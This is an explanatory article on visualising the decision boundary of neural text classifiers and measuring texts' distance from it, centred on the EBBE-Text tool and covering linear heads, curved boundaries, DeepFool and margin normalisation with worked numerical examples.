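# Visualising the decision boundary of a neural text classifier and how far texts lie from it

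## How a neural network sorts texts into two classes

Text classification assigns a text to a category according to its content. Examples include spam filtering and sentiment analysis, which separates favourable from unfavourable reviews. A neural network first turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then separates the vectors of one class from those of the other. The surface between them is the decision boundary. The farther a text's vector lies from this surface, the more it would have to shift for the text to change class. Researchers draw the boundary and the texts around it because the network's millions of parameters are hard to interpret directly.

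In *EBBE-Text* (2022), the paper on their tool for visualising text classifiers, Delaforge, Azé and colleagues examined a set of Amazon reviews. One customer wrote of a book, "The book came in a short amount of time, and was in great condition." The researchers kept only reviews that had the lowest or highest rating and no more than 64 words. The customer's rating therefore determines whether a review is labelled positive or negative.

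### From the review to a vector

The first step cuts the review into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word such as "book" usually stays whole, while a rare one is split into several pieces. Some pipelines alter the text first. *Fine-grained Sentiment Classification using BERT* (2019) strips digits, punctuation and accents and converts everything to lower case, so the comma in the book review would not reach the network.

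The encoder, the largest part of the network, then turns the tokens into a single vector. BERT, a widely used encoder, is a language model that learned from large amounts of unlabelled text by predicting hidden words from their neighbours. Its smaller version, BERT-base, has 12 layers, accepts at most 512 tokens and represents each token by 768 numbers, according to *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (2019). Each layer recomputes every token's vector from the vectors of the other tokens, so the final vector for "great" depends on the word "condition" beside it.

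That leaves one vector per token, but the classifier needs one for the whole review. BERT adds a marker token, which stands for no word, to the start of every text and uses the marker's final vector as a summary of the text. *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) notes that this is efficient because only one token's vector goes on to the classifier, and tests whether vectors from several layers and tokens make a better summary. The textbook chapter *Masked Language Models* mentions a simpler alternative, the sum or mean of all the tokens' final vectors. Recurrent networks, an older design, process the words one at a time and build up a vector for the text as they go. Each method produces a text embedding, which is a point in the high-dimensional representation space.

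Some classifiers have an extra layer between BERT and the final decision, so "text embedding" could mean the vector before or after that layer. *Improving BERT Fine-tuning with Embedding Normalization* (2019) describes a design in which the marker's vector passes through an additional layer with a nonlinear (tanh) response before the last linear step. Delaforge and colleagues count the network's last layer as the classifier and everything before it as the encoder, so for them the text embedding is the vector that enters the last layer.

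### From the vector to a class

That last layer is the classification head. In the simplest case it holds one weight for each coordinate of the text embedding and one further number, the bias. It multiplies each coordinate by its weight, adds up the products and adds the bias:

s = w · h + b

Here h is the text embedding, w the vector of weights, b the bias and s the score. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, also call the score the logit. It can take any value from minus to plus infinity. The logistic function converts it into a probability:

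P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of zero gives a probability of 0.5, and the points with that score make up the decision boundary. A positive score puts the text in the positive class, and a negative score puts it in the negative class. The score is the natural logarithm of the odds of the positive class, so a score of 4 means odds of about 55 to 1, or a probability of 0.982. Doubling the score to 8 raises the probability only to 0.9997, because the logistic function flattens at both ends.

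Many heads have two outputs instead of one, a separate score for each class, and turn the pair into probabilities with the softmax function. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results:

P(positive) = e^(s₊) / (e^(s₊) + e^(s₋))

For two classes this is the same model in another notation. Dividing the top and the bottom of the fraction by e^(s₊) gives

P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s₊ − s₋)))

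which is the logistic function applied to the difference of the two scores. Each score is linear in the text embedding, so the difference is linear too:

s₊ − s₋ = (w₊ − w₋) · h + (b₊ − b₋)

A head with two outputs therefore reduces to one weight vector, w = w₊ − w₋, and one bias, b = b₊ − b₋. Some descriptions, including the formula in *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?*, omit the bias, so b = 0.

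Invented numbers make the reduction concrete. Suppose that the encoder gives the book review only three coordinates, h = (2, −1, 0.5).

| | Weights | Bias | Score for the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive output | (1.0, −0.5, 0.2) | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| Negative output | (−0.5, 0.7, 0.2) | 0.3 | −1.3 |
| Difference | (1.5, −1.2, 0) | −0.2 | 4.0 |

The two scores differ by 4.0, and applying the difference vector directly to the embedding gives the same value. The network predicts the positive class with a probability of 0.982. The decision depends only on the difference between the scores, so the third coordinate, which raises both equally, has no effect on it. Someone who inspected the positive output alone would wrongly conclude that the third coordinate matters.

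### What training changes

The network starts with an encoder already trained on unlabelled text and a new head with arbitrary weights. Training then adjusts both, using texts with known labels, to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. For the book review with its positive label, the loss is −ln 0.982, or about 0.02. If the customer had clicked one star by mistake, the label would be negative and the same prediction would give a loss of −ln 0.018, or about 4.0.

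Gradient descent reduces the loss in small steps. For a linear head, as Jurafsky and Martin show, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight is the error (the predicted probability minus the true label, 1 or 0) multiplied by the matching coordinate of the embedding. For a review with a score of 4.0 and the correct label, 1, the error is −0.018 and the weights hardly change. If the review is mislabelled 0, the error is 0.982, and one step at a learning rate of 0.1 lowers its score to about 3.4. A confidently classified text with a wrong label therefore has a large effect on the weights, which is one reason to look for wrong labels.

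Training can update all the parameters, including the encoder's, or only the task-specific ones in the head. *On the rate of convergence of a classifier based on a Transformer encoder* (2021) mentions both options for sorting restaurant reviews.

When the encoder is frozen, training moves the boundary but leaves each text's embedding unchanged. The head is then a logistic regression on fixed vectors. Its loss is convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

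Fine-tuning the whole network adjusts the encoder as well, so training moves both the texts and the boundary. The encoder learns to place positive and negative reviews where a flat boundary can separate them, and their final positions reflect the labels as well as the language. Two book reviews that differ in a single decisive word may end up far apart. The loss is also no longer convex, so separate training runs can produce different embeddings and a different boundary, and pictures of two networks trained on the same reviews may not match.

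Sources differ on how much of a pretrained model is usually fine-tuned. *PLEX* (2025), a paper on explaining text classifiers, states that fine-tuning typically trains the whole of BERT. The chapter *Masked Language Models* says that the model is typically frozen or minimally adjusted, often by updating only the last few layers. Readers of a boundary picture should therefore check how the classifier was trained. The same chapter says that language models are now more commonly used through prompting, in which a user asks for the answer in plain words, than through a classifier with its own head. EBBE-Text is a tool for classifiers with their own head.

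### Why the weights cannot simply be read

A linear head on BERT-base consists of 768 weights and a bias. In an older kind of classifier, such a list would be informative. For example, Jurafsky and Martin score a film review using six hand-made features, including the number of positive words (weight 2.5), the number of negative words (weight −5.0) and the presence of "no" (weight −1.2). The review contains three positive words and two negative ones, and its total score is 0.833, which gives a 0.70 probability that it is positive. A reader can see from the weights that the two negative words lower the score by 10.

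The coordinates of a text embedding have no descriptive names. In *Panorama des outils de visualisation pour l’explicabilité en apprentissage profond*, a survey of visualisation tools, Delaforge, Azé and colleagues (2023) judge it impossible to explain why a given coordinate has its value or what that value represents. Rotating all the embeddings and the weight vector together changes their coordinates without changing any score, so the scores alone give no reason to attach a meaning to any particular coordinate. Any meaning a coordinate has comes from the encoder's computation, which involves millions of parameters.

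*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes one kind of transparency, in which each input, parameter and calculation in a model has an intuitive explanation. Lipton notes that even a linear model lacks this transparency if its features are anonymous. A simple head on top of an opaque encoder lacks it for the same reason.

### Explaining a prediction after the fact

The other approach is post-hoc explanation, which gathers information about a trained model's predictions without retraining it. Lipton distinguished four common kinds. Delaforge and colleagues adopt his list with small changes, and their tool covers three of the four.

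| Kind | An example from Lipton | Counterpart in EBBE-Text |
|---|---|---|
| Text explanation | A second model writes a justification of the prediction | None |
| Visualisation | A flat map of the embeddings, with similar items close together | Maps of the texts, a drawing of the boundary, highlighted words |
| Local explanation | A simple linear model that imitates the network around one input | Comparison within a locality, a group of texts whose embeddings lie close together |
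| Explanation by example | A list of the cases nearest to the input in the model's own space | The neighbours of a chosen text and their predicted classes |

The categories overlap. Lipton classes saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that most affect the output, as local explanation, whereas Delaforge and colleagues class such displays as visualisation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a later survey, puts scores for the relevance of input features in a separate category. The meaning of "local" also varies. For Lipton, a local explanation concerns the model's behaviour around a single input, but in EBBE-Text it concerns a whole neighbourhood of real texts.

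The closest predecessor of the boundary picture is explanation by example, which reports the cases that a model treats as most similar to the one at hand. Lipton credits the idea to Caruana and colleagues, who proposed it in 1999. A boundary picture also shows which side of the boundary each of those cases falls on and how far it is from the boundary. Lipton also warned that post-hoc explanations often do not reveal how the model actually works and can be plausible but misleading.

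Delaforge and colleagues drew up six questions that a user of a text classifier would want to answer. The first is whether the prediction for a given text is correct and how uncertain it is. For the book review, the label shows whether the prediction is correct, and Delaforge and colleagues treat the distance to the boundary as a sign of its uncertainty. The second question is whether there are similar or slightly different texts nearby, and which class the model assigns to them. If the model classified a review with almost the same wording but a slower delivery as negative, the user would learn something about how much delivery times affect the prediction.

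Two of the questions compare a locality with the whole collection. One is whether predictions are distributed differently there, and which localities deserve a closer look. The other is which words are typical of the locality, and whether the model treats texts with those words differently elsewhere. For example, "condition" might appear with praise in reviews of second-hand books and with complaints in reviews of electronics. A further question is which words, or combinations of words, influence predictions the most. The last is whether the network works as expected and whether the labels contain anomalies. For example, an enthusiastic review that is labelled negative but lies far on the positive side of the boundary suggests that the customer clicked the wrong star.

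A drawing of the boundary and the distances is expected to help with five of the six. Other displays, such as a list of a locality's most relevant words and the texts themselves, show which words are typical of it.

Alexis Delaforge, Jérôme Azé, Sandra Bringay, Caroline Mollevi, Arnaud Sallaberry and Maximilien Servajean, all based in Montpellier, developed EBBE-Text, short for "Explanations By Boundary Exploration in the Text representation space". They showed a first version at a French conference in 2021, presented the full system at IEEE VIS in October 2022 and published it in *IEEE Transactions on Visualization and Computer Graphics* in 2023. The tool handles only two classes and works with any classifier that turns each text into a vector and then separates the vectors linearly. It draws the boundary as a straight line, with texts from one local region of the vector space on either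 side. It is meant to let experts and beginners compare the prediction for a text with the predictions for its close neighbours. Delaforge and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can display the rules inside a network with millions of parameters, but they hope that regularities among neighbouring texts will give users some insight into those rules and more reason to trust the model.

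## What the decision boundary is and in which space it lies

The decision boundary is the set of points where the classifier's score is zero. The score depends on the text embedding, which depends on the vectors in earlier layers, which depend on the words. The same classifier therefore has a boundary in each of these spaces, with a different shape in each. Delaforge and colleagues draw the boundary in the representation space, where it is flat.

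### The flat boundary in the representation space

For a linear head, the boundary consists of all vectors h that satisfy

w · h + b = 0

This equation describes a straight line in two dimensions and a plane in three. In BERT-base's 768 dimensions, it describes a hyperplane, a flat surface of 767 dimensions.

In the invented example of the book review, the weights were (1.5, −1.2, 0), the bias was −0.2, and the embedding (2, −1, 0.5) had a score of 4.0. Lowering the first coordinate from 2 to −2/3 would make the score zero, so the point (−2/3, −1, 0.5) lies on the boundary. So does (−2/3, −1, 100), because the third weight is zero.

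The score changes at a constant rate along a straight line between two embeddings. If one review scores 4.0 and another −2.0, the point halfway between their embeddings scores 1.0, and the line crosses the boundary two thirds of the way from the first to the second. A line between two embeddings with positive scores stays on the positive side. Moving an embedding at right angles to w does not change its score or bring it nearer to the boundary, however far it moves.

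With more than two classes, the boundary consists of several flat pieces, each part of the hyperplane for one pair of classes. Together the pieces divide the space into one convex region per class. *Decision Potential Surface* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the boundary as the points where two classes tie and no third class is more probable. A text with class probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 is on the boundary, but one with 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 is not.

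Whether the boundary is flat depends on which vector counts as the text embedding. In classifiers with an extra tanh layer before the last linear step, the boundary is flat in the space of that layer's outputs and generally curved in the space of its inputs. Tanh also keeps every output coordinate between −1 and 1, so texts can only reach the part of the flat boundary inside that range.

### The curved boundary in earlier layers

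Let z be the output of an earlier layer and g the calculation that the rest of the encoder performs on it, so that h = g(z). The boundary in that layer is the set of all z for which

w · g(z) + b = 0

If g is not linear, this surface is generally curved. Suppose that an earlier layer represents each text by two numbers, u and v, that the rest of the encoder turns them into h = (h₁, h₂) = (u², v), and that the score is h₁ − h₂. The boundary is then the straight line h₁ = h₂ in the representation space and the parabola v = u² in the earlier layer. In the earlier layer, the points (1, 0.5) and (−1, 0.5) both score 0.5, but the point halfway between them, (0, 0.5), scores −0.5, so the line segment joining the two positive points crosses the boundary twice.

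In BERT the curvature comes from nonlinear functions within each layer and from attention, the step that mixes the token vectors. The space of token vectors is also much larger than the representation space. A text of 20 tokens enters BERT-base as 20 × 768 = 15,360 numbers, and a text of 21 tokens as 16,128. Texts of different lengths therefore lie in different spaces, each with its own boundary, unless filler tokens pad the shorter text. The encoder maps texts of any length into one space of 768 dimensions, where they can be compared.

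Karimi, Derr and Tang (2019), in *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, used repeated crossings to measure how convoluted an image classifier's boundary is. To get points on the boundary, their method, DeepDIG, first constructs "borderline instances", which are images that resemble real ones and for which the network gives two classes almost the same probability.

DeepDIG starts from a real image of one class. An autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, alters the image slightly so that the classifier puts it in the other class. A second autoencoder alters the result so that it returns to the first class. The two altered images lie close to the boundary on opposite sides. DeepDIG averages them pixel by pixel and replaces whichever image has the same predicted class as the average with that average. It repeats this until the average's predicted probabilities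 for the two classes differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.0001. The search fails if an average lands in a third class.

Karimi and colleagues then classify points along a straight line between two borderline instances and count how often the predicted class changes. More changes indicate a more convoluted boundary. For a two-class linear head, this count would be uninformative in the representation space, because the boundary there is a hyperplane and a straight line between two of its points stays within it.

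### How near and how curved the boundary is around images

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured how closely the curved boundary surrounds real inputs, using images rather than texts. They took 100 test images that the networks classified correctly from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each image, they searched for the smallest change to the pixel values that would alter the predicted class. They then searched for the smallest such change at right angles to the first, and continued until they had 50 directions.

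The table shows each network's accuracy after a change of a given length in the first or tenth direction. One network had ordinary training, and the other had adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered images to the training set.

| Length of change | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarial, 1st direction | Adversarial, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
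| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |

These lengths are small. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. A change of length 0.25, spread evenly over them, shifts each by about 0.0045, or roughly one step on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. For the network with ordinary training, a change of that length crosses the boundary for almost every image in the first direction and for about 90% of images in the tenth.

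A flat boundary could not produce this result. The shortest path to a hyperplane follows a single direction, and moving at right angles to that direction never reaches the hyperplane. With ten classes, each image has nine other classes it could be assigned to, so nine flat pieces of boundary could account for at most nine of the 50 directions, ignoring the limits on pixel values.

Paiton and colleagues also sampled 100 random directions between those they had found and located the boundary along each. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly and slowly as they added directions. They conclude that the boundary stays close to an image throughout a large continuous region, which contradicts the idea that misclassified near-copies of an image are isolated points. Their search is approximate, so the distances it finds are upper limits on the true distances. They excluded boundary points whose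 pixel values fell outside the permitted range.

They measured curvature on 50 of the images, in ten directions for each image. They used the first and second derivatives of the difference between two classes' scores to calculate how sharply the boundary bends in each direction along its surface. At every boundary point, the boundary bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter and farther from the images. The training method affected distance and curvature far more than the network's design or accuracy did, so two classifiers with similar accuracy can have very different boundaries.

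Their pictures are flat slices through the space of images. A slice preserves distances and the shape of the boundary, which a two-dimensional map of the whole space cannot do. However, a slice through one image will hardly ever contain another real image, so it cannot show a user how the classifier labels similar real examples, which is the purpose of EBBE-Text.

### The boundary among texts

Unlike an image, a text cannot change by an arbitrarily small amount. For example, no word lies halfway between "great" and "poor". There are finitely many texts of a given length, and the classifier gives each one a score. A score of exactly zero would be a coincidence, so usually no text has that score.

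In the space of texts, the boundary consists only of pairs of nearly identical texts with different predictions. If the book review scores 4.0 with "great condition", 0.6 with "fair condition" and −2.5 with "poor condition", the boundary runs between the "poor" version and each of the other two, since the texts in each pair differ in only one word.

Such pairs must exist, because if the tokens of any positive text are replaced one at a time with those of any negative text of the same length, the prediction has to change at some step. Many of the texts in between will be nonsense, and whether to count them is a matter of choice. Listing the pairs is hard because there are so many texts to check. The book review has 16 tokens, counting each word and punctuation mark as one, so with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, about 480,000 texts differ from it by a single replacement, before any insertions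 or deletions.

The two texts in a pair need not lie close together in the representation space, or close to the hyperplane. In the invented example, a single word moved the score from 4.0 to −2.5. Conversely, two reviews with no words in common may have neighbouring embeddings. The line between two embeddings crosses the hyperplane at an exact point, but usually no text has its embedding there.

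For this reason, the methods for images do not work directly on text. DeepDIG depends on averaging two inputs, and the average of two words is not a word. Paiton and colleagues adjust thousands of pixel values by tiny amounts and need second derivatives with respect to the input, which do not exist for a choice between words. Researchers could apply both methods to token vectors, where averages and derivatives exist, but they would then measure the boundary around a text mostly at vectors that do not correspond to any sequence of words.

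### Language models that classify by prompt

A language model prompted to classify a review answers with a label instead of using a separate classification head. Its last layer scores every token in the vocabulary. In *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) read the label tokens' scores from open models and took the label with the highest score as the prediction.

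With two label tokens, this works like a head with two outputs, so the boundary is a hyperplane in the space of the model's final vectors. The label words determine the hyperplane, and the rest of the prompt affects where the review's vector lies. The boundary therefore depends on both the model and the prompt. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the arbitrary labels "Foo" and "Bar", predictions flipped.

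The researchers studied in-context learning, in which the prompt contains labelled examples and the model's parameters stay the same. Most of the examples were pairs of numbers, such as "64 24", each with a label. After 128 examples, the models labelled 2,500 further pairs on a 50 × 50 grid, which the researchers coloured by the answers. In the simplest task, a straight line could separate the classes, and conventional methods such as a support vector machine found a smooth boundary. The language models, which ranged from a Llama model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-4o, produced fragmented regions. Wherever the colour changes, the model gave different answers to two nearly identical prompts.

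Accuracy did not reveal that the boundaries were fragmented. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B became more accurate with more examples at about the same rate as the conventional classifiers, but the extra examples did not reliably smooth the boundary. Changing the order of the same 32 examples also changed its shape. Fine-tuning on 1,000 artificial classification tasks smoothed the boundary more when it altered the token embeddings or the attention layers than when it altered only the final linear layer. This may be because the final layer can only move a flat surface, while the earlier layers determine the shape of that surface in the input space.

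These results are of historical interest, since they concern models from 2023 and 2024. They also provide little evidence about how language models classify real texts. For tasks such as sentiment analysis and hate speech detection, Zhao and colleagues reduced each text's embedding to two coordinates with t-SNE, a method for making two-dimensional maps, and put those numbers in the prompt instead of the text. They acknowledge that the reduction introduces confounding factors. An irregular boundary in such a picture may come from the map, the model's handling of numbers, or both.

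### The Decision Potential Surface

When a language model answers in free text, there are no longer just two classes. Liang and colleagues treat every possible output as a class of its own. For a Qwen-3 model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and outputs of up to 32,768 tokens, the number of classes has about 170,000 digits. Nobody can compare them all, so they define the boundary through the two most probable outputs, y₁ and y₂. For a prompt x, the decision potential is

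Φ(x) = (log P(y₁ | x) − log P(y₂ | x))²

The Decision Potential Surface consists of these values for all prompts, like heights on a landscape. The boundary is the contour at height zero, where the two most likely outputs are equally probable. For a prompt whose two most likely outputs have probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, the logarithms differ by 0.69 and the potential is 0.48.

For an ordinary two-class classifier, the difference between the log-probabilities is the absolute value of the score s, so the potential is s². The book review has a score of 4.0, so its potential is 16. Squaring removes the sign, so the potential alone does not show which class was predicted. The potential also measures confidence, not distance in any space.

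To estimate the potential, Liang and colleagues sample K outputs from the model and use the two most probable among them. The estimate is exact if the sample contains both the best output, with probability p₁, and the second best, with probability p₂. The chance of missing at least one of them is no more than

(1 − p₁)^K + (1 − p₂)^K

If the two most likely outputs have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the chance that 20 samples miss at least one of them is less than one in a thousand. If the sample contains the best output and another whose log-probability is within η of the second best, the error is at most η(2Δ + η), where Δ is the true difference between the two best log-probabilities. Liang and colleagues also give a bound that shrinks with the square root of K, but its proof applies Hoeffding's inequality, a result about averages, to the maximum of a sample, so the bound based on finding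 the two best outputs is safer.

The guarantee is impractical for long answers. When outputs averaged 7,505 tokens, the most probable output of Llama-3.1-8B had a mean probability of 5.86 × 10⁻¹³, so the bound would require trillions of samples. Liang and colleagues recommend examining one token at a time in such cases. Classification with a one-token label requires no sampling if the user can read the model's scores for all tokens.

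The experiments compare small samples with a larger one, of up to 20,000 outputs, because the true value cannot be obtained. The estimates stabilise quickly, but this does not prove that the larger sample contained the two best outputs. The two best outputs can also be very similar. Where the potential was below 0.1, they differed on average by 15% in normalised edit distance, compared with 32% across all outputs with a potential below 10. A prompt can therefore lie near this boundary because the model scores two phrasings of the same answer almost equally.

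The definition has the same problem as any boundary among texts, because prompts are discrete. An exact tie is unlikely, and the contour at height zero may contain no prompt. Liang and colleagues draw the contour in their pictures by interpolation. They take the model's last hidden vector for each prompt, place the prompts on a two-dimensional map with UMAP, and estimate the heights between them. Cubic interpolation gives slightly negative heights in sparse areas, although the height is a square and cannot be negative.

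Liang and colleagues use UMAP only for display. They calculate the potential at the actual prompts, before any projection, and their error results do not depend on the map, but some of their visual conclusions do. For example, they report that the surface becomes smoother and flatter after alignment, the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. UMAP does not affect the heights, but whether the surface looks smooth depends on which prompts UMAP places next to each other.

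## Measuring how far a text lies from the boundary

A text's distance to the decision boundary is the length of the shortest straight line from its embedding to that boundary. For a linear head, a short formula gives this distance exactly. No such formula exists for the curved boundary in earlier layers or for the words themselves, so researchers use other measures. Which texts count as close can depend on the measure used.

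### The distance for a linear head

The shortest line from a point to a hyperplane meets it at a right angle, so the line is parallel to the weight vector w. Manning and Nayak use this fact to derive the distance in their lecture *Support vector machines and machine learning on documents*. Support vector machines use the flat boundary with the greatest distance to the nearest training texts, but the derivation applies to any linear head.

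Let h be an embedding with the score s = w · h + b, and let ‖w‖ be the length of the weight vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Moving h a distance t against the direction of w leads to the point

h − t w / ‖w‖

Because w · w = ‖w‖², the score at this point is s − t‖w‖, which reaches zero when t = s / ‖w‖. For a text with a negative score, t is negative, because the boundary lies in the other direction. The distance is therefore

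d = |s| / ‖w‖

and the boundary point, the point of the boundary closest to h, is

h* = h − (s / ‖w‖²) w

Suppose the weights are (3, 4), the bias is −5 and a text has the embedding (1, 1). The score is 3 + 4 − 5 = 2, which gives a probability of 0.88. The weight vector has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so the distance to the boundary is 2 / 5 = 0.4. The nearest boundary point is (1, 1) − (2/25)(3, 4) = (0.76, 0.68). Its score is 2.28 + 2.72 − 5 = 0, which confirms that it lies on the boundary.

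The invented book review has a score of 4.0 and the weights are (1.5, −1.2, 0), so its distance from the boundary is 4.0 / 1.92 = 2.08. Changing only the first coordinate also reached the boundary, but required a longer move of 2.67. For a head with two outputs, w is again the difference between the two outputs' weight vectors.

In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) give the same formula for the boundary point and extend it to more than two classes. For each class other than the predicted one, they divide the gap between the two classes' scores by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. The smallest result is the distance to the nearest boundary. The class across that boundary need not be the second most probable. For example, a class that trails by 1 point is 2 units away if the weight difference has length 0.5, while one that trails by 2 points is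 0.5 units away if the weight difference has length 4.

### The missing bias in EBBE-Text's formula

EBBE-Text needs a boundary point for each text in order to draw the boundary. The formula that Delaforge and colleagues print for it is, in the notation used here,

u = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w

It uses w · h where the formula above uses the whole score, w · h + b. In the worked example, this replaces the score of 2 with 7 and gives the point (0.16, −0.12). The score at that point is −5. The point lies 1 unit beyond the boundary on the negative side, and 1.4 units from the text instead of 0.4.

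The printed formula is correct for a head without a bias, whose boundary passes through the origin. Some classifiers have such a head, but course notes from McGill University call the bias essential because some classes cannot be separated without it. With a single coordinate, for example, a head without a bias can only place its boundary at zero, so it cannot separate negative texts near 1 from positive ones near 3.

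The formula also works with some ways of absorbing the bias into the embeddings, but not all. Stanford's textbook chapter *Support vector machines* mentions a common method, which adds a coordinate that always equals 1 and treats the bias as its weight. The embedding in the example becomes (1, 1, 1) and the weights become (3, 4, −5). The formula then gives the point (0.88, 0.84, 1.2), at a distance of 0.28. Its score is zero, but no text can have this embedding, because the last coordinate must be 1. Allowing that coordinate to change makes the distance too short.

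Shifting the origin onto the boundary avoids this error. The point of the boundary closest to the origin is (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting it from the embedding gives (0.4, 0.2). The printed formula maps this to (0.16, −0.12), and adding (0.6, 0.8) back gives the correct boundary point, (0.76, 0.68).

Omitting the bias therefore shifts every boundary point by the same vector. This leaves the distances between boundary points correct but makes the distances from texts to boundary points wrong. EBBE-Text builds its neighbour graph from both texts and boundary points, so a large uncorrected bias could change which texts it links to the boundary. The printed formula does not show whether the software corrects for a bias.

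### What the distance adds to the score

Within one model, ‖w‖ is the same for every text, so ranking texts by distance gives the same order as ranking them by the absolute value of the score. Ranking by the probability of the predicted class also gives this order, but with different spacing. Doubling the score doubles the distance but hardly raises a probability that is already near 1.

Delaforge and colleagues describe a text's horizontal position in EBBE-Text's detailed view both as its distance to the boundary and as the network's output probability. The difference affects how to read the view, because plotting probabilities would crowd together the texts classified with high confidence, which plotting distances would keep apart.

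A text's distance from the boundary, unlike its score, has the same unit as the distances between texts. If a text lies 0.4 from the boundary, the model assigns the same class to every text whose embedding is less than 0.4 away from its own. A score of 2 alone doesn't determine such a radius.

The distance also stays the same when the weights and the bias are multiplied by the same positive number, according to lecture slides from LMU Munich. In the example, changing the weights to (15, 20) and the bias to −25 leaves the boundary in place and the distance at 0.4, but raises the score from 2 to 10 and the probability from 0.88 to 0.99995. If all training texts are on the correct side of the boundary, training can keep lowering the loss just by scaling up the weights and bias. A high probability may therefore be due to large weights as much as to the text's position. Texts close to the boundary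 may or may not be ambiguous to human readers.

### Why distances from two models cannot be compared directly

Multiplying every embedding by 10 and dividing the weights by 10 leaves all scores unchanged. In the example, the embedding becomes (10, 10) and the weights become (0.3, 0.4), so the score is still 3 + 4 − 5 = 2. But the length of the weight vector falls to 0.5, which raises the distance from 0.4 to 4. The two models make the same predictions with the same confidence, so a text that lies 4 from one model's boundary is not necessarily safer from a change of label than a text that lies 0.4 from another's.

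Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, point out that the same thing can happen inside a network. If the layers use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, we can multiply one layer's weights by a positive constant and divide the next layer's weights by the same constant. The predictions stay the same, but the distances change. To correct for this, they calculate the variance of each coordinate over the training examples, add the variances and divide each distance by the square root of the sum. If that square root is 2 in the original example, it becomes 20 after the rescaling, and the normalised distance is 0.2 in both cases.

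Jiang and colleagues used normalised distances to predict how much less accurate image classifiers would be on new images than on their training images. Three of their networks correctly classified almost all training images but only 55.2%, 70.6% and 85.1% of test images. The more accurate a network was on the test images, the larger its normalised distances on the training images tended to be, so the distances gave information about test accuracy that training accuracy did not.

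### Changing the neighbours without changing the scores

Dividing by the overall spread does not help if the space stretches in only some directions. In the worked example, the boundary is a straight line at right angles to (3, 4). Stretching the plane fourfold parallel to this line moves the texts only along the boundary, so every score and distance to the boundary stays the same without any change to the head. The table shows the effect on three invented reviews.

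| Review | Original embedding | Stretched embedding | Score | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (1.48, 0.64) | 2 | 0.4 |
| B | (1.4, 0.7) | (3.08, −0.56) | 2 | 0.4 |
| C | (0.52, 0.36) | (1, 0) | −2 | 0.4 |

Before the stretch, A lies 0.5 from B and 0.8 from C, so its nearest neighbour is B, which has the same predicted class. Afterwards, A lies 2.0 from B but still 0.8 from C, so its nearest neighbour is C, a review with the opposite prediction. The model's predictions for all three reviews are unchanged.

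An encoder that ends in an unrestricted linear step could include such a stretch without changing the training loss. The predictions therefore do not determine which texts are neighbours. A user who compares a review with its neighbours in EBBE-Text relies on the encoder's arrangement of the texts, and part of that arrangement may not affect the decision. Normalising the distances as Jiang and colleagues do would add an error. The stretch increases the variance of the embeddings, so the normalised distances to the boundary would shrink although the true distances stay the same.

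### Distances to a curved boundary

In earlier layers, the distance is still the smallest shift that makes two classes tie, which is how *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) defines it. Jiang and colleagues call the exact calculation intractable for a deep network. The usual substitute treats the score as if it changed at a constant rate from the current point:

d ≈ |s| / ‖∇s‖

Here ∇s is the gradient, the vector of the score's slopes along each coordinate. For a linear head, the gradient is w everywhere and the formula is exact. On a curved surface, the formula can overestimate or underestimate the distance.

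The earlier example of a curved boundary was the parabola v = u², with the score u² − v. At the point (1, 0.5), the score is 0.5 and the gradient is (2, −1), so the estimate is 0.5 / 2.24 = 0.224, while the true distance is 0.244. At (0, 1), the estimate is 1 but the true distance is 0.866, because the closest points on the parabola are on either side of (0, 1) rather than directly below it.

DeepFool improves the estimate by repeating it. It moves to where the boundary would be if the score were linear, recalculates the gradient there, and continues until the predicted class changes. From (1, 0.5), two steps reach the parabola almost exactly, for a total shift of 0.245. From (0, 1), however, the gradient always points along the v axis, so the method arrives at (0, 0) and still gives a distance of 1. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not always find the smallest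 shift.

The choice of method can affect the measured distance considerably. For one network that classified handwritten digits, DeepFool found shifts that averaged 20% of the length of the image vector. A faster, single-step method needed shifts as long as the image vector itself to change the class of 90% of the images.

### Sensitivity as a sign of nearness

Fisher information measures how much a model's probabilities change when its input shifts slightly. For two classes, with p the probability of the positive class, the Fisher information matrix is

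G = p(1 − p) ∇s ∇sᵀ

A small shift η changes the output by about ½ ηᵀGη, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The matrix has only one eigenvalue above zero,

λ = p(1 − p) ‖∇s‖²

which is the sensitivity in the most sensitive direction. In the worked example, λ is 0.105 × 25 = 2.6 at the text and 0.25 × 25 = 6.25 on the boundary.

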